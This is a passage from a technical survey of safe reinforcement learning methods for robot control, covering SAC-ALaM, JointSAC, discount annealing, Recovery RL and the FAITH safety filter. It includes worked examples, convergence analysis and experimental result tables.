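The three-variable model from the worked example helps explain why. Let l be the multiplier's error and m the curvature of the return, and let the policy converge fully before each multiplier update. Without the penalty, the policy's violation is −l/m, and a multiplier step of size ρ changes the error to l(1 − ρ/m). With m = 0.1 and ρ = 5, the error grows 49-fold and changes sign. With the penalty, the violation is −l/(m + ρ) and the error becomes lm/(m + ρ), which is about 2% of its previous size for the same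 values. The penalty shrinks the violation before the multiplier changes, so the multiplier does not overshoot.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding:

- At each iteration, the algorithm finds the policy that exactly minimises the penalised objective.
- The networks can represent every function exactly, and F is the true value for the new policy, so the critic has no error or tracking lag.
- The return is concave in the policy, and F is convex.
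- The return and F are bounded and change continuously with the policy.

The convexity assumption fails in ordinary tasks. For example, a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or right, but the average of those two policies drives into it. The usual way to avoid this assumption is to rewrite the problem in terms of how often the policy visits each state and action. Zhang and colleagues keep the assumption because that approach is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

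The proof also requires λ* to exist. If some starting states are infeasible, their multipliers have no finite optimum, so the theorem does not cover the case that made RCRL's ceiling necessary. The multipliers converge only weakly, meaning that their averages over any fixed region converge but the value at an individual state may not. The theorem is therefore a poor basis for reading λ(s) as a risk score at a single state.

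### Experiments with ALaM

Zhang and colleagues tested SAC-ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds and four million environment steps per run. The agents ranged from a simple point robot to a simulated ant, and the tasks included navigation and running under a speed limit. Four of the baselines also used SAC:

| Method | Multiplier | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | Single, gradient ascent | Strong oscillations, severe violations on the hardest tasks |
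| SAC with PID control | Single, PID | Milder oscillations, often lower return |
| SAC with an augmented Lagrangian | Single, quadratic penalty | Milder oscillations, often lower return |
| FAC | Network, gradient ascent | Strong oscillations, too cautious on the hardest tasks |
| SAC-ALaM | Network, quadratic penalty and regression | Stable, best overall balance of return and cost |

SAC-ALaM had the highest normalised return and the lowest normalised cost, averaged across the eight tasks over the last 10% of training. Its results also varied less from task to task than those of the other methods, which included two on-policy algorithms and one based on dynamic programming.

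To isolate the effect of the regression, Zhang and colleagues trained a version that kept the quadratic penalty but updated the multiplier network by gradient ascent. This version oscillated more, earned less reward and was less safe. That is good evidence that the update rule matters, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from the repeated steps and how much from the cut-off at zero. They did not report results for regression without the penalty.

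They also mapped the learned multipliers at different speeds. On the Goal task, SAC-ALaM's multipliers rose around obstacles as the agent's speed increased, which fits its longer braking distance. They fell inside the obstacles, because a faster agent leaves sooner and so incurs less cost. This pattern held even at speeds that the agent had rarely reached in training. FAC's multipliers, by contrast, became almost uniformly high at high speed. These maps are more convincing than a return curve alone, but Zhang and colleagues judged them by physical intuition. A comparison with a computed feasible set, like the one Yu and colleagues made for the double integrator, would be a stricter test of whether the multipliers identify the states from which no policy can avoid a violation.

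## JointSAC: a fast safety critic inside the task value

RCRL and its successors balance reward against danger with a learned multiplier, which can oscillate or grow without limit. In October 2026, Rao and colleagues proposed a method that needs no multiplier, and JointSAC is its neural network version. The method's safety critic evaluates the current policy and caps the task value of each action, so reward above the cap does not count.

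Rao and colleagues reverse the sign of the safety value, so that positive means safe. We write g(s) = −h(s) and call the reversed safety value the safety margin. A car that will stop 5 m short of an obstacle has a margin of +5, and one that will overrun it by 2 m has a margin of −2.

### The joint Bellman equation

The joint value of an action is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, g(s)} + γ min{r + E[V(s′)], Y(s, a)}

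where V(s′) is the highest joint value of any action in s′, and Y(s, a) is the safety margin if the agent takes action a and then follows its current policy. When both minima select the reward term, the equation reduces to r + γE[V(s′)], the ordinary Bellman equation for reward. The full version adds an adversary that observes the agent's action and then chooses the worst disturbance.

This example uses r = 1, γ = 0.99, an expected next value of 100 and a present margin g(s) above 1. The last column shows the effect of multiplying all margins by a scale K = 10.

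| Safety margin of the action | Joint value | Joint value with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| +150 | 100 | 100 |
| +40 | 39.6 | 100 |
| −50 | −49.5 | −495 |

Without scaling, the second action loses most of its value even though it is safe, because its margin caps its value below the return it could earn. A larger K removes this cap and lowers the unsafe action's value further.

Rao and colleagues also derive the equation from optimal stopping. In this derivation, an imaginary inspector can halt the agent at any moment and replace all later reward with, roughly, the safety margin at that point. The inspector chooses the moment that minimises the agent's return, and the agent acts to maximise that minimum.

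The equation is circular. The policy takes the action with the highest joint value Q. That policy determines the safety margin Y, and Y changes Q. A solution is a pair (Q, Y) in which Y is the safety margin of the policy that Q produces, and Q solves the joint equation with Y as the cap.

### How a small change in value moves the critic's target

Each half of the loop is a contraction. With repeated updates, the safety critic converges to a single solution if the policy stays fixed, and so does the joint value if the critic stays fixed. The full loop need not be a contraction, because the policy switches abruptly when one action's value overtakes another's.

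Suppose an agent in state 1 has only one action, which leads to state 2. There it can choose action A, with a margin of +5, or action B, with a margin of −5. The reward in state 1 is 1, the present margin there is 10, and γ is 0.99.

| Joint values in state 2 | Chosen action | Critic's target in state 1 | New joint value in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10.00, B 9.99 | A | 5.05 | 5.01 |
| A 10.00, B 10.01 | B | −4.85 | −4.79 |

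Changing one value by 0.02 moves the new joint value in state 1 by 9.8, whereas a contraction with γ = 0.99 would move it by at most 0.0198. In this example the jump soon reverses, because B's cap lowers its value and the policy returns to A. But the jump still violates the usual two-timescale proof's assumption that the critic's target changes smoothly with the slow variable.

### Replacing one target with a set

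When A and B tie exactly, both are best choices, so the critic has no single target. Rao and colleagues handle this with set-valued analysis. They hold the joint values fixed and collect every policy that takes a highest-valued action in each state. The critic may then move toward the safety margin of any of these policies, or in any weighted mixture of those directions. Since each direction comes from a contraction, the critic ends up in a bounded set wherever it starts. Without ties, the set contains only the margin of the one best policy.

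The proof replaces smoothness with a weaker property. A small enough change in the joint values can break a tie, but it cannot turn a clearly worse action into the best one. Near a tie, the set of possible targets can therefore shrink suddenly but not expand suddenly. This is enough to show that the critic stays close to the set while the joint values change slowly.

The joint value, the slow learner, responds to the critic's long-run average effect. If the critic spends 70% of its time near the first row of the table and 30% near the second, the joint value in state 1 moves toward 0.7 × 5.01 − 0.3 × 4.79, or about 2.1. These shares can differ between runs, so the joint value also has a set of possible directions. Rao and colleagues prove that its path eventually follows a solution of this averaged system. That result does not rule out endless cycling, so they need further assumptions to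 prove convergence.

### Invariance and convergence

An action is viable if it keeps the agent inside the largest feasible set whatever the adversary does. A table of joint values is a safe configuration if every viable action has a value of at least zero and every other action has a value of −κ or lower under some disturbance, where κ > 0. In a safe configuration, the policy always chooses a viable action, so an agent that starts in the largest feasible set never leaves it.

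By the invariance theorem, joint values that start in a safe configuration remain in one. If they start less than κ/2 away from a safe configuration, the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)t). Each update advances the time t by the joint critic's step size.

The theorem requires negative certification, which means that at K = 1 the safety critic must give every non-viable action a margin of −σ or lower, for some σ > 0, under the disturbance used to define the safe configuration. This must hold for all joint values near a safe configuration. Rao and colleagues can prove that viable actions get non-negative margins, because those actions lead to states where the policy is already known to be safe. They assume negative certification because non-viable actions lead outside the largest feasible set, where the proof does not establish the critic's output.

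Discounting can violate this assumption. A car at 20 m/s that is 20 m from an obstacle can just stop in time if it brakes at 10 m/s². If it first coasts for a tenth of a second, it is 18 m away and will overrun by 2 m even under full braking. With ten decisions a second, the discounted safety equation then gives the car a margin of −0.6 for γ = 0.99 but +0.6 for γ = 0.98. At the lower discount factor, even a perfectly trained critic rates the car as safe.

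The invariance theorem also requires

K ≥ ((1 − γ)R_max + κ)/(γσ)

where R_max is the largest reward per step. The convergence theorem needs a larger scale,

K ≥ (2 − γ)R_max/((1 − γ)δ)

where δ is the smallest margin, at K = 1, that any policy from a safe configuration has anywhere in the largest feasible set. With R_max = κ = 1, γ = 0.99 and σ = δ = 0.01, the first bound is about 102 and the second is 10,100. Safety therefore needs a much smaller K than the best return does.

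Above the second bound, the cap never affects a viable action, so the joint equation for viable actions becomes the ordinary reward equation restricted to those actions. This equation is a contraction with a unique solution. The joint values converge to that solution, and the policy earns the best safe return.

Both theorems apply to finite sets of states, actions and disturbances, with a table entry for every combination. They assume unbiased samples, bounded estimates and the usual two-timescale step sizes, so the ratio of the joint critic's step to the safety critic's must tend to zero. An extension allows entries to update at different times, provided each receives a lasting share of the updates.

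The convergence theorem also assumes that the joint values end up near a safe configuration. Rao and colleagues do not prove that training reaches this region from an arbitrary start, so the guarantee is local. They also note that the guarantee does not cover safety during training, which would require a safe starting point and a safe way to explore.

At the limit, as in RCRL, the critic has the same sign as the optimal safety value throughout the largest feasible set, but its magnitude may differ.

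If K is below the second bound, the policy may lose some return. Rao and colleagues bound this loss by the return that an agent would sacrifice to keep a margin of at least

ζ = (2 − γ)R_max/((1 − γ)K)

from every state in the largest feasible set. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, K = 1,010 corresponds to a required margin of 0.1. This bound applies only if some policy can keep that margin. In a continuous environment, the largest feasible set usually includes states with margins arbitrarily close to zero, such as a car standing almost against the obstacle. No finite K then satisfies either requirement.

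### An exact test on the double integrator

Rao and colleagues tested the theory on a double integrator with 60,379 states and nine actions. The moving point had to stay between positions −1 and 1, but its reward was highest at 1.2. An inner loop trained the safety critic to convergence for the current policy, and an outer loop then updated the joint value. This corresponds to a step-size ratio of zero.

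They compared the method with three ways of combining separately computed task and safety values:

- The hard mask chooses the action with the highest task value among those the safety critic rates as safe.
- The projection chooses the safe action closest to the one with the highest task value.
- The least-restrictive filter uses the task policy's action if it is safe and otherwise switches to the safest action.

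The table shows how much return each method loses compared with the best safe policy. No method violated the constraint.

| Method | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | 0.301 | 0.507 |
| Projection | 0.301 | 0.507 |
| Least-restrictive filter | 0.452 | 0.820 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.541 | 3.04 |
| Joint value, K = 5,000 | 1.108 | 3.56 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.2 |

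The joint method matched the best safe policy at K = 20,000, but at K = 10,000 it did worse than the hard mask. Lowering K reduced return without causing violations, as the theorems predict.

The hard mask's loss comes from the task values, which included the reward at 1.2 as if the agent could later leave the permitted range to collect it. The mask blocked the exit, but the agent still chose its earlier actions using those values. Rao and colleagues ruled out an inaccurate critic by checking that it allowed exactly the viable actions in every state of the largest feasible set.

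The joint value avoids this mistake by including the safety restriction in its estimates of future reward. However, the reference solution, which does not use K, also includes the restriction. Rao and colleagues computed that solution by running value iteration over viable actions only, which amounts to applying the mask while learning the task values. The test therefore shows the benefit of learning task values under the safety restriction, rather than a special advantage of a cap. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) similarly proves that training with a sufficiently permissive safety filter need not reduce performance. But the joint method does not need to know the viable actions in advance, because it learns the safety critic alongside the task values.

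### Learning rates in theory and practice

JointSAC replaces the tables with neural networks and trains its policy with SAC. A second policy learns to produce harmful disturbances. Rao and colleagues use these learning rates:

| Learner | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Safety critic | 0.001 |
| Joint critic | 0.0005 |
| Disturbance policy | 0.0005 |
| Agent's policy | 0.0001 |

Both critics update at every step, so the ratio of their nominal rates is always 0.5, but it must tend to zero for the theorem to apply. With step sizes of n^(−0.6) and n^(−0.8), for example, the ratio would fall to 0.5 after 32 updates and to about 0.05 after five million. Rao and colleagues report that their setting gave stable training in a reasonable time, with about five million steps.

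In JointSAC, the ratio between the learning rates of the safety critic and the policy network may matter more than the ratio between those of the two critics. The safety critic evaluates the policy network, whose nominal learning rate is a tenth of the critic's. In the theorem, the policy switches at once to the best action, but a policy network moves toward it over many updates. This probably turns some sudden jumps in the critic's target into gradual changes that the critic can follow. However, both critics use target networks with an update rate of 0.005. In the one-state model from the worked example, such a network can limit a critic's speed so much that doubling the critic's learning rate makes little difference.

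The experiments do not establish how much the ratio matters. The reported ablation varies only K, from 200 to 2,000 in steps of 200, in four environments. Return generally rose with K and safety changed little, but training on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, became unstable at high values of K.

A large K also amplifies the safety critic's errors. With K = 1,200, an error of 0.01 in the original margin becomes an error of 12 in the cap. A high Lagrange multiplier has a similar effect, so even without a multiplier, the designer must still choose how strongly the critic's output should influence the policy. In JointSAC, the designer makes this choice once for each environment and keeps it fixed during training.

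### Results in eleven environments

The main experiments used three locomotion tasks, in which the robot had to stay upright, and eight tasks with speed limits. In all of them, an adversary pushed the robot's torso. Rao and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested every trained policy for 300 episodes.

The safety filter in the table is least-restrictive and uses a separately trained critic. Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) first improves reward, then moves the policy back toward the constraint. The baselines also trained against an adversary, and the Lagrangian methods had a cost limit of zero. Each cell gives the average return, then the average cost, with a cost of 1 for each time step in violation.

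| Environment | JointSAC | Safety filter | PCPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0 | 1,374 / 0 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 | 35 / 1.00 | 506 / 0.60 | 1,000 / 0 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 / 0 | 973 / 0 | 850 / 0.01 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Ant speed, v0 | 941 / 0 | 674 / 0.05 | −1,510 / 0.04 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 |
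| Ant speed, v1 | 941 / 0 | 633 / 0 | −2,916 / 0.38 | 63 / 1.03 | 582 / 0.97 |
| HalfCheetah speed, v0 | 1,783 / 0 | 986 / 0.01 | 453 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| HalfCheetah speed, v1 | 2,238 / 0 | 1,152 / 0 | 422 / 0 | 2,296 / 0.36 | 1,687 / 0.47 |
| Hopper speed, v0 | 1,056 / 0 | 974 / 0 | 937 / 0.90 | 1,016 / 1.38 | 1,046 / 17.06 |
| Hopper speed, v1 | 1,329 / 0.02 | 1,001 / 0 | 1,039 / 0.01 | 1,274 / 4.11 | 1,027 / 0 |
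| Walker2d speed, v0 | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 640 / 0.22 | 1,583 / 1.56 | 462 / 0.76 |
| Walker2d speed, v1 | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 829 / 0.11 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

JointSAC had the highest return in six environments, and its average cost never exceeded 0.03. On the inverted pendulum, its return was within one point of the maximum. In the other four environments, every baseline with a higher return also had a higher cost.

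The safety filter was the method closest to JointSAC in safety. Both had an average cost of zero in seven environments, and the filter was slightly safer on Hopper and on the second Hopper speed task. JointSAC's main advantage over the filter was its return, which was nearly three times as high on Hopper and more than three times as high on the Walker2d speed tasks.

The very large cost for PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah probably comes from one unsafe run. The standard deviation across seeds was 341, almost exactly what one unsafe run and four safe ones would produce. As with FAC, the cost limit of zero may also have put the Lagrangian methods at a disadvantage.

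Tuning also contributed to JointSAC's low costs. For each environment, Rao and colleagues chose the largest K that caused no violations or instability, which gave values between 200 and 1,200. The results show that the method can be safe and effective with a well-chosen K, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a new environment where the designer cannot test several values.

A separate experiment shows how the policy affects what the safety critic learns. Rao and colleagues rewarded the inverted pendulum's cart for moving right, with position limits at −0.8 m and 0.8 m. The region the critic rated as safe first expanded to the right, the rewarded direction, and later approached the largest feasible set. A low margin on the left halfway through training may therefore mean only that the current policy has not yet learned to act safely there.

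### Annealing the safety discount

JointSAC gradually raises the safety critic's discount factor from 0.85 to 0.99 during training, which is called annealing. Rao and colleagues take this idea from Fisac and colleagues. The joint critic's discount factor stays at 0.99. The table shows the effect of annealing on the car that will overrun the obstacle by 2 m.

| Safety discount | Sweeps to halve an initial error | Discounted margin (true margin −2) |
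|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4 | +10.0 |
| 0.95 | 14 | +3.8 |
| 0.98 | 34 | +0.6 |
| 0.99 | 69 | −0.6 |

Raising the discount makes the critic's target more accurate, slows the critic's learning, and also changes the target's value. For this car, the correct output falls from +10.0 to −0.6 even if the policy never changes, so the discount schedule alone can cause tracking lag.

Annealing also shrinks the separation between the two critics during training, whereas the theorem requires it to grow. In the one-state model, a critic's effective rate is its learning rate times (1 − γ), so the safety critic starts out 30 times as fast as the joint critic but is only twice as fast once its discount reaches 0.99. Network learning rates do not translate directly into this model, but the direction of the change is clear.

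*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents ACQL, an algorithm that trains robots to reach a sequence of goals under safety rules that can change between goals. During training, ACQL applies a hard mask that allows only actions with a safety margin above a limit, usually zero, and chooses the one with the highest reward value. It learns the safety critic fastest, the reward critic more slowly and the discount slowest.

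The convergence proof applies the two-timescale theorem twice. The first application holds the discount fixed, so that the safety critic converges for the current policy and then the reward critic converges to its optimum. The second treats the two critics together as the fast learner and the discount as the slow one. In the proof, the discount follows dγ/dt = 1 − γ and so approaches 1, although the printed update rule would settle at 1/2. In the limit, the safety critic should give the undiscounted safety margin.

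This proof has two weaknesses. First, it uses the ordinary theorem without showing that the critic's target changes smoothly, although the policy switches abruptly between actions. Second, the safety critic's contraction disappears as the discount γ approaches 1. If an agent never leaves a safe state, for example, the critic may never fully correct an initial overestimate of that state's danger. With a critic step size of n^(−0.6) and 1 − γ shrinking as 0.2/n, update n removes a fraction 0.2n^(−1.6) of the remaining error. About 62% of the initial error then remains forever, even though the step sizes can meet all the stated conditions. If 1 − γ instead shrinks as 0.2n^(−0.2), the error goes to zero. The discount therefore has to approach 1 more slowly than the proposition requires.

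In practice, Manganaris and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.0001 for both critics. The safety discount starts at 0.80, rises to 0.97 after 250,000 steps and reaches its cap of 0.98 by 500,000 steps. It therefore stops changing within the first tenth of the five million training steps, although in the theorem it changes the slowest. The researchers found the cap necessary for accurate learning, although the doomed car in the table still has a positive margin at 0.98.

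On tasks with safety constraints, ACQL still succeeded in 75% of test episodes on average, compared with 5% for a version that limited the discounted sum of costs. This supports learning the worst violation rather than the total cost, but the experiments did not compare different discount schedules.

Other methods reduce the need for annealing. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) computes safety values over a bounded time horizon, which keeps the updates stable without a discount. The sign-preserving operator from El-Hajj and colleagues would not work as JointSAC's cap, because it gives every safe state a margin of zero. The cap would then remove nearly all the reward from safe actions, whatever the value of K.

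*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates stability from accuracy by using targets with a random length. The algorithm draws a number of steps n from a geometric distribution with continuation probability λ and takes the worst violation over those steps. With probability δ^n, it also includes the critic's estimate for the state reached after n steps. Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as λ goes to 1. With λ = δ = 0.99, each full sweep cuts the largest error by at least half, while the one-step equation with γ = 0.99 takes about 69 sweeps to do the same.

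Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated and real humanoid robots that had to keep their balance and avoid collisions. Their method predicted both the boundary of the safe set and the size of the safety margin better than a one-step critic whose discount rose from 0.9 to 0.99. But they trained each safety critic for a fixed policy. In JointSAC the policy keeps changing, so a target that spans 100 steps on average would either need fresh data or partly reflect an older policy.

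## Safety critics trained separately from the task policy

JointSAC's safety critic evaluates the same policy that pursues reward, so every change in that policy moves the critic's target. In another design, the critic evaluates a separate backup policy that ignores reward and only minimises danger. A safety filter uses this critic to decide when to correct the task policy's actions. The critic's target no longer depends on the task policy, and the critic approximates the optimal safety value. But the critic still has to evaluate actions that the backup policy would never take, and the task policy has to learn while a filter changes its actions.

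### The value of a backup policy

The ideal output of a backup critic is

Q^opt(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q^opt(s′, a′)}

This is the worst violation that will occur if the agent takes action a once and then acts as safely as possible. The task policy does not appear in the equation, so it does not affect the solution. The discount that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019 makes that solution unique.

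In the braking example, the car is 25 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. A critic that evaluates a driver who brakes at 5 m/s² rates every action in this state as unsafe. A backup critic assumes that full braking will follow the current action, so it assigns a value of −4.0 to braking at 5 m/s² for 0.1 s, and the filter lets the driver continue. If the driver keeps braking at that rate, the value rises by half a metre for every metre travelled and reaches zero 15 m from the obstacle, when the car is moving at 17.3 m/s. The filter must then take over because only full braking can stop the car in time.

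With continuous actions, an algorithm cannot check every a′, so a network called the backup actor learns to choose an action that approximately minimizes the critic's estimate. The critic's target still changes as the backup actor improves, although the backup actor has no reward incentive to choose unsafe actions. Like SAC-Lagrangian's policy, the backup actor also tends to choose actions whose values the critic underestimates, and the critic then trains on those underestimates.

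### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) divides the agent into a task policy trained only on reward and a recovery policy trained only to reduce danger. A critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. If the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy train on stored examples of violations before the task begins, so the task policy does not have to cause every violation they learn from.

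Such a switch can interfere with the task policy's learning. Suppose the task policy proposes accelerating, the recovery policy brakes instead, and the algorithm records braking as the action. The task policy then never learns what happens when it proposes accelerating, and may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one, which treats the recovery policy as part of the environment.

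Recovery RL compares its method with five earlier ones that handle reward and safety in a single policy. In six simulated domains, the method achieved between 2 and 20 times as many task successes per violation, roughly speaking, as the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it achieved three times as many.

Recovery RL uses separate task and recovery policies, but its safety critic evaluates the agent that combines them, so the critic's target changes whenever either policy changes. The target also depends on the critic's own output, because the recovery policy takes over when the critic's risk estimate exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, for example, raising an estimate from 0.29 to 0.31 switches control to the recovery policy and can abruptly change the target for earlier states.

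### When a filter costs no reward

Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that the best return with a perfect safety filter equals the best return of any safe policy. A perfect filter leaves an action unchanged if it keeps the agent inside the largest feasible set, and otherwise replaces it with one that does. The result holds because this filter makes every policy safe and doesn't alter policies that are already safe. A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy.

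The theorem assumes that training starts inside the largest feasible set and that the filter never changes. Under these assumptions, any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one. Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training in tests on Safety Gymnasium, and the filtered agents' final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

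The task policy does not need a description of the filter, but it has to train with the filter in place. Otherwise it can keep proposing the same unsafe action and oscillate as the filter overrides it. It may also plan for rewards that the filter blocks, as happened with the hard mask in the JointSAC comparison.

### FAITH step by step

A learned filter is neither perfect nor fixed. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, combined one with a backup critic and a task policy that trains through the filter. Their method, published in October 2026, has four learned parts:

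1. The backup actor learns to choose the action with the lowest predicted danger in states from a large replay buffer.
2. The safety critic, Q_h, trains on the discounted safety equation. The backup actor supplies the next action for its target, and a target network rates that action.
3. The filter is a network that adds a correction to the task policy's proposed action. It trains to keep the correction small and to bring the critic's output below zero by a chosen margin.
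4. The task policy trains with PPO on the rewards that the filtered actions earn. Its objective contains no safety term, and the filter stays fixed during each policy update.

Some training trajectories include actions from the backup actor. These enter the replay buffer but not the PPO update. They give the critic data on what happens when the backup actor is in control. Without that data, the critic's target would rely on a guess. The buffer also keeps old dangerous transitions after the task policy has learned to avoid them.

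If a is the proposed action and a_f the filtered one, the filter's loss is

‖a_f − a‖² + λ max{0, Q_h(s, a_f) + δ}

where δ is the safety margin. Here λ is a weight that rises to a preset maximum, rather than a learned multiplier. Suppose δ = 0, the proposed action has a predicted danger of 0.2, and each unit of correction lowers it by 0.1. Two units would make the action safe. With λ = 20, however, the loss is smallest at one unit, which leaves a predicted danger of 0.1. The filter makes the full correction only if λ is at least 40.

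The same loss also determines what the filter does when no action is safe. The predicted danger of the action that minimizes the loss is then at most D²/λ above the lowest possible value, where D is the largest distance between two actions. For actions between −1 and 1, λ = 400 limits this excess to 0.01. The filter can therefore reduce harm it can't fully prevent without switching to another controller.

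Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to show that a perfect version of this filter would preserve the best safe return. They do not claim a guarantee for the learned filter, because discounting, a finite λ and network errors can all make it wrong.

### FAITH's results

On a double integrator whose reward lay outside the permitted range, FAITH was safe in every test episode that began in the largest feasible set. Its average return was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for an analytically computed controller, and both had an average peak violation of 0.15. RCRL's results varied widely between runs. On a Safety Gym task in which a car drives in a circle, FAITH was again safe in every episode, while every competing method had some violations. In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times and tested the safest of three late checkpoints from each run.

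They then trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to stay out of protected areas, which represented the space around people. In one task the robot had to walk at a given speed, and in the other it was also pushed at the start of each episode. The alternative filter used a simplified model of the robot's motion, and the filter's gain determined how late it intervened.

| Method | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: return |
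|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Simplified model, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Simplified model, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In walking, FAITH failed in two of 4,096 episodes and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The simplified filter with a gain of 1 did almost as well, with about 12 failures and nearly the same return. In the push task, FAITH's safety rate was 0.93 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and its return was much lower. The robot learned to fall away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance, and these falls did not count as unsafe. In episodes where every method failed, FAITH's deepest entry into the area averaged 0.153 m, compared with 0.165 m for the best alternative. Zhang and colleagues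 showed both behaviours on a real robot but did not measure its safety rate.

The next table shows how changing parts of the method affected the results. Each cell gives the return, then the share of safe episodes.

| Version | Double integrator | Car in a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −220.6 / 100% | 19.2 / 100% |
| New task policy behind a finished, fixed filter | −221.1 / 99.98% | 18.5 / 100% |
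| Task policy not trained through the filter | −230.5 / 97.5% | 9.0 / 98.4% |
| No backup rollouts | −221.6 / 83.9% | 18.2 / 97.7% |
| Half the maximum λ | −220.5 / 99.99% | 18.5 / 99.5% |
| A quarter of the maximum λ | −208.2 / 0.01% | 19.0 / 95.3% |

Holding the filter fixed made little difference, so in these tasks the task policy could evidently be trained with a filter that was still learning. Training through the filter mattered much more, as the car earned less than half the return without it.

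The weight λ can matter as much as a Lagrange multiplier. On the double integrator, halving the maximum λ barely affected safety, but halving it again made almost every episode unsafe. FAITH removes the conflict between reward and safety from the task policy's objective, but the filter still has to balance keeping corrections small against reducing predicted danger.

### Exploitation through the filter

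FAITH's task policy never follows the safety critic's gradient, so it cannot exploit underestimates in the way SAC-Lagrangian's policy does. It can still learn by trial and error to take dangerous actions that pass the filter and earn reward. The filter does follow the critic's gradient, so it can replace one unsafe action with another whose danger the critic underestimates.

Suppose ten actions all have a true danger of +0.1, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. The critic has a 31% chance of rating any given action as safe, but a 97% chance of rating at least one of the ten as safe. Requiring a margin of 0.2 lowers the 97% to 50%. When no action is safe, a filter that searches more actions is therefore more likely to find a critic error.

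This may explain why the share of safe episodes on the car task fell from 100% to 96.9% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the filter network with a search, although the critic and task policy were the same. The search sampled 1,025 actions and chose the acceptable one closest to the proposal. For the humanoid, they also penalised the backup actor for straying from actions in the replay buffer, because the critic is less reliable for actions outside it.

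### Actions the backup policy never takes

A critic that is accurate for the backup policy may still misjudge actions the task policy proposes. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The safety critic's input was a compact description of the scene, which a separate network produced from camera images. A policy trained only for safety may never grasp the bag, so its data contain little about lifting or dragging it.

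Their filter needs more from the critic than the correct sign. It limits how fast the safety margin can shrink, rather than waiting until the margin is gone. In the sign convention used here (theirs is reversed), an action is acceptable if

Q_h(s, a) ≤ αV_h(s)

when V_h(s), the backup policy's value, is negative. (The full rule adds a small safety buffer.) For the car at −5 with α = 0.85, the next value has to be −4.25 or lower. Braking at 5 m/s² gives −4.0, so the filter raises it to about 6.2 m/s² long before full braking becomes necessary. To do this well, the critic has to predict how much each action changes the danger.

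Nakamura and colleagues filled half of the replay buffer with data from the task policy and half with data from the safety policy. They tested the filters on a fixed lifting motion that always spilled the sweets without a filter. A critic trained without the task policy's data allowed erratic movements, and the sweets spilled in 20% of trials. With the mixed data, the filter removed the upward part of the motion and slid the bag along the table.

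With mixed data, the training target for task-policy data also uses that policy's next action, a′, so the backup critic partly evaluates what happens if the task policy stays in control. This may make a recoverable state look more dangerous. The task policy was fixed in this experiment, so its contribution to the target did not change. If the task policy were still learning, the same procedure would bring back some of the tracking lag that the separate critic was meant to remove. FAITH avoids this by taking a′ from the backup actor for all data.

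A second experiment used a learned task policy that sometimes spilled the sweets. Across 60 trials per method, the policy succeeded in 38% without a filter and spilled in the rest. A filter that switched abruptly to the safety policy prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the robot stalled instead. The gradual filter also prevented every spill and raised success to 80%. Both filters used the same critic, so this gain does not come from the mixed data. The gain also depended on a smooth measure of danger. With an ordinary classifier that jumped between "safe" and "failed", the gradual filter's success rate stayed at 38%.

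FAITH has the opposite coverage gap because its buffer consists mainly of filtered task behaviour. To fill the gap, it adds trajectories in which the backup actor takes some of the actions. Without them, the double integrator's safety rate fell to 83.9%, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points. Two fully safe runs and one with about 52% safe episodes would produce almost the same figures, so the gap probably caused one run in three to fail. A separate critic needs data from both policies, which requires extra training and time spent on behaviour that earns no reward.

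*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* compared pretrained and online versions of its critic, whose correct output does not depend on the task policy. On a large map where a car had to avoid pedestrians and a military zone, the pretrained critic allowed almost no violations. The online critic reduced violations by 83% compared with a Lagrangian method but did not eliminate them. A critic takes time to learn even a fixed target, so training it separately does not remove its initial error. A separate critic is therefore safest when it is trained before the task begins.

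### State-only and state-action critics

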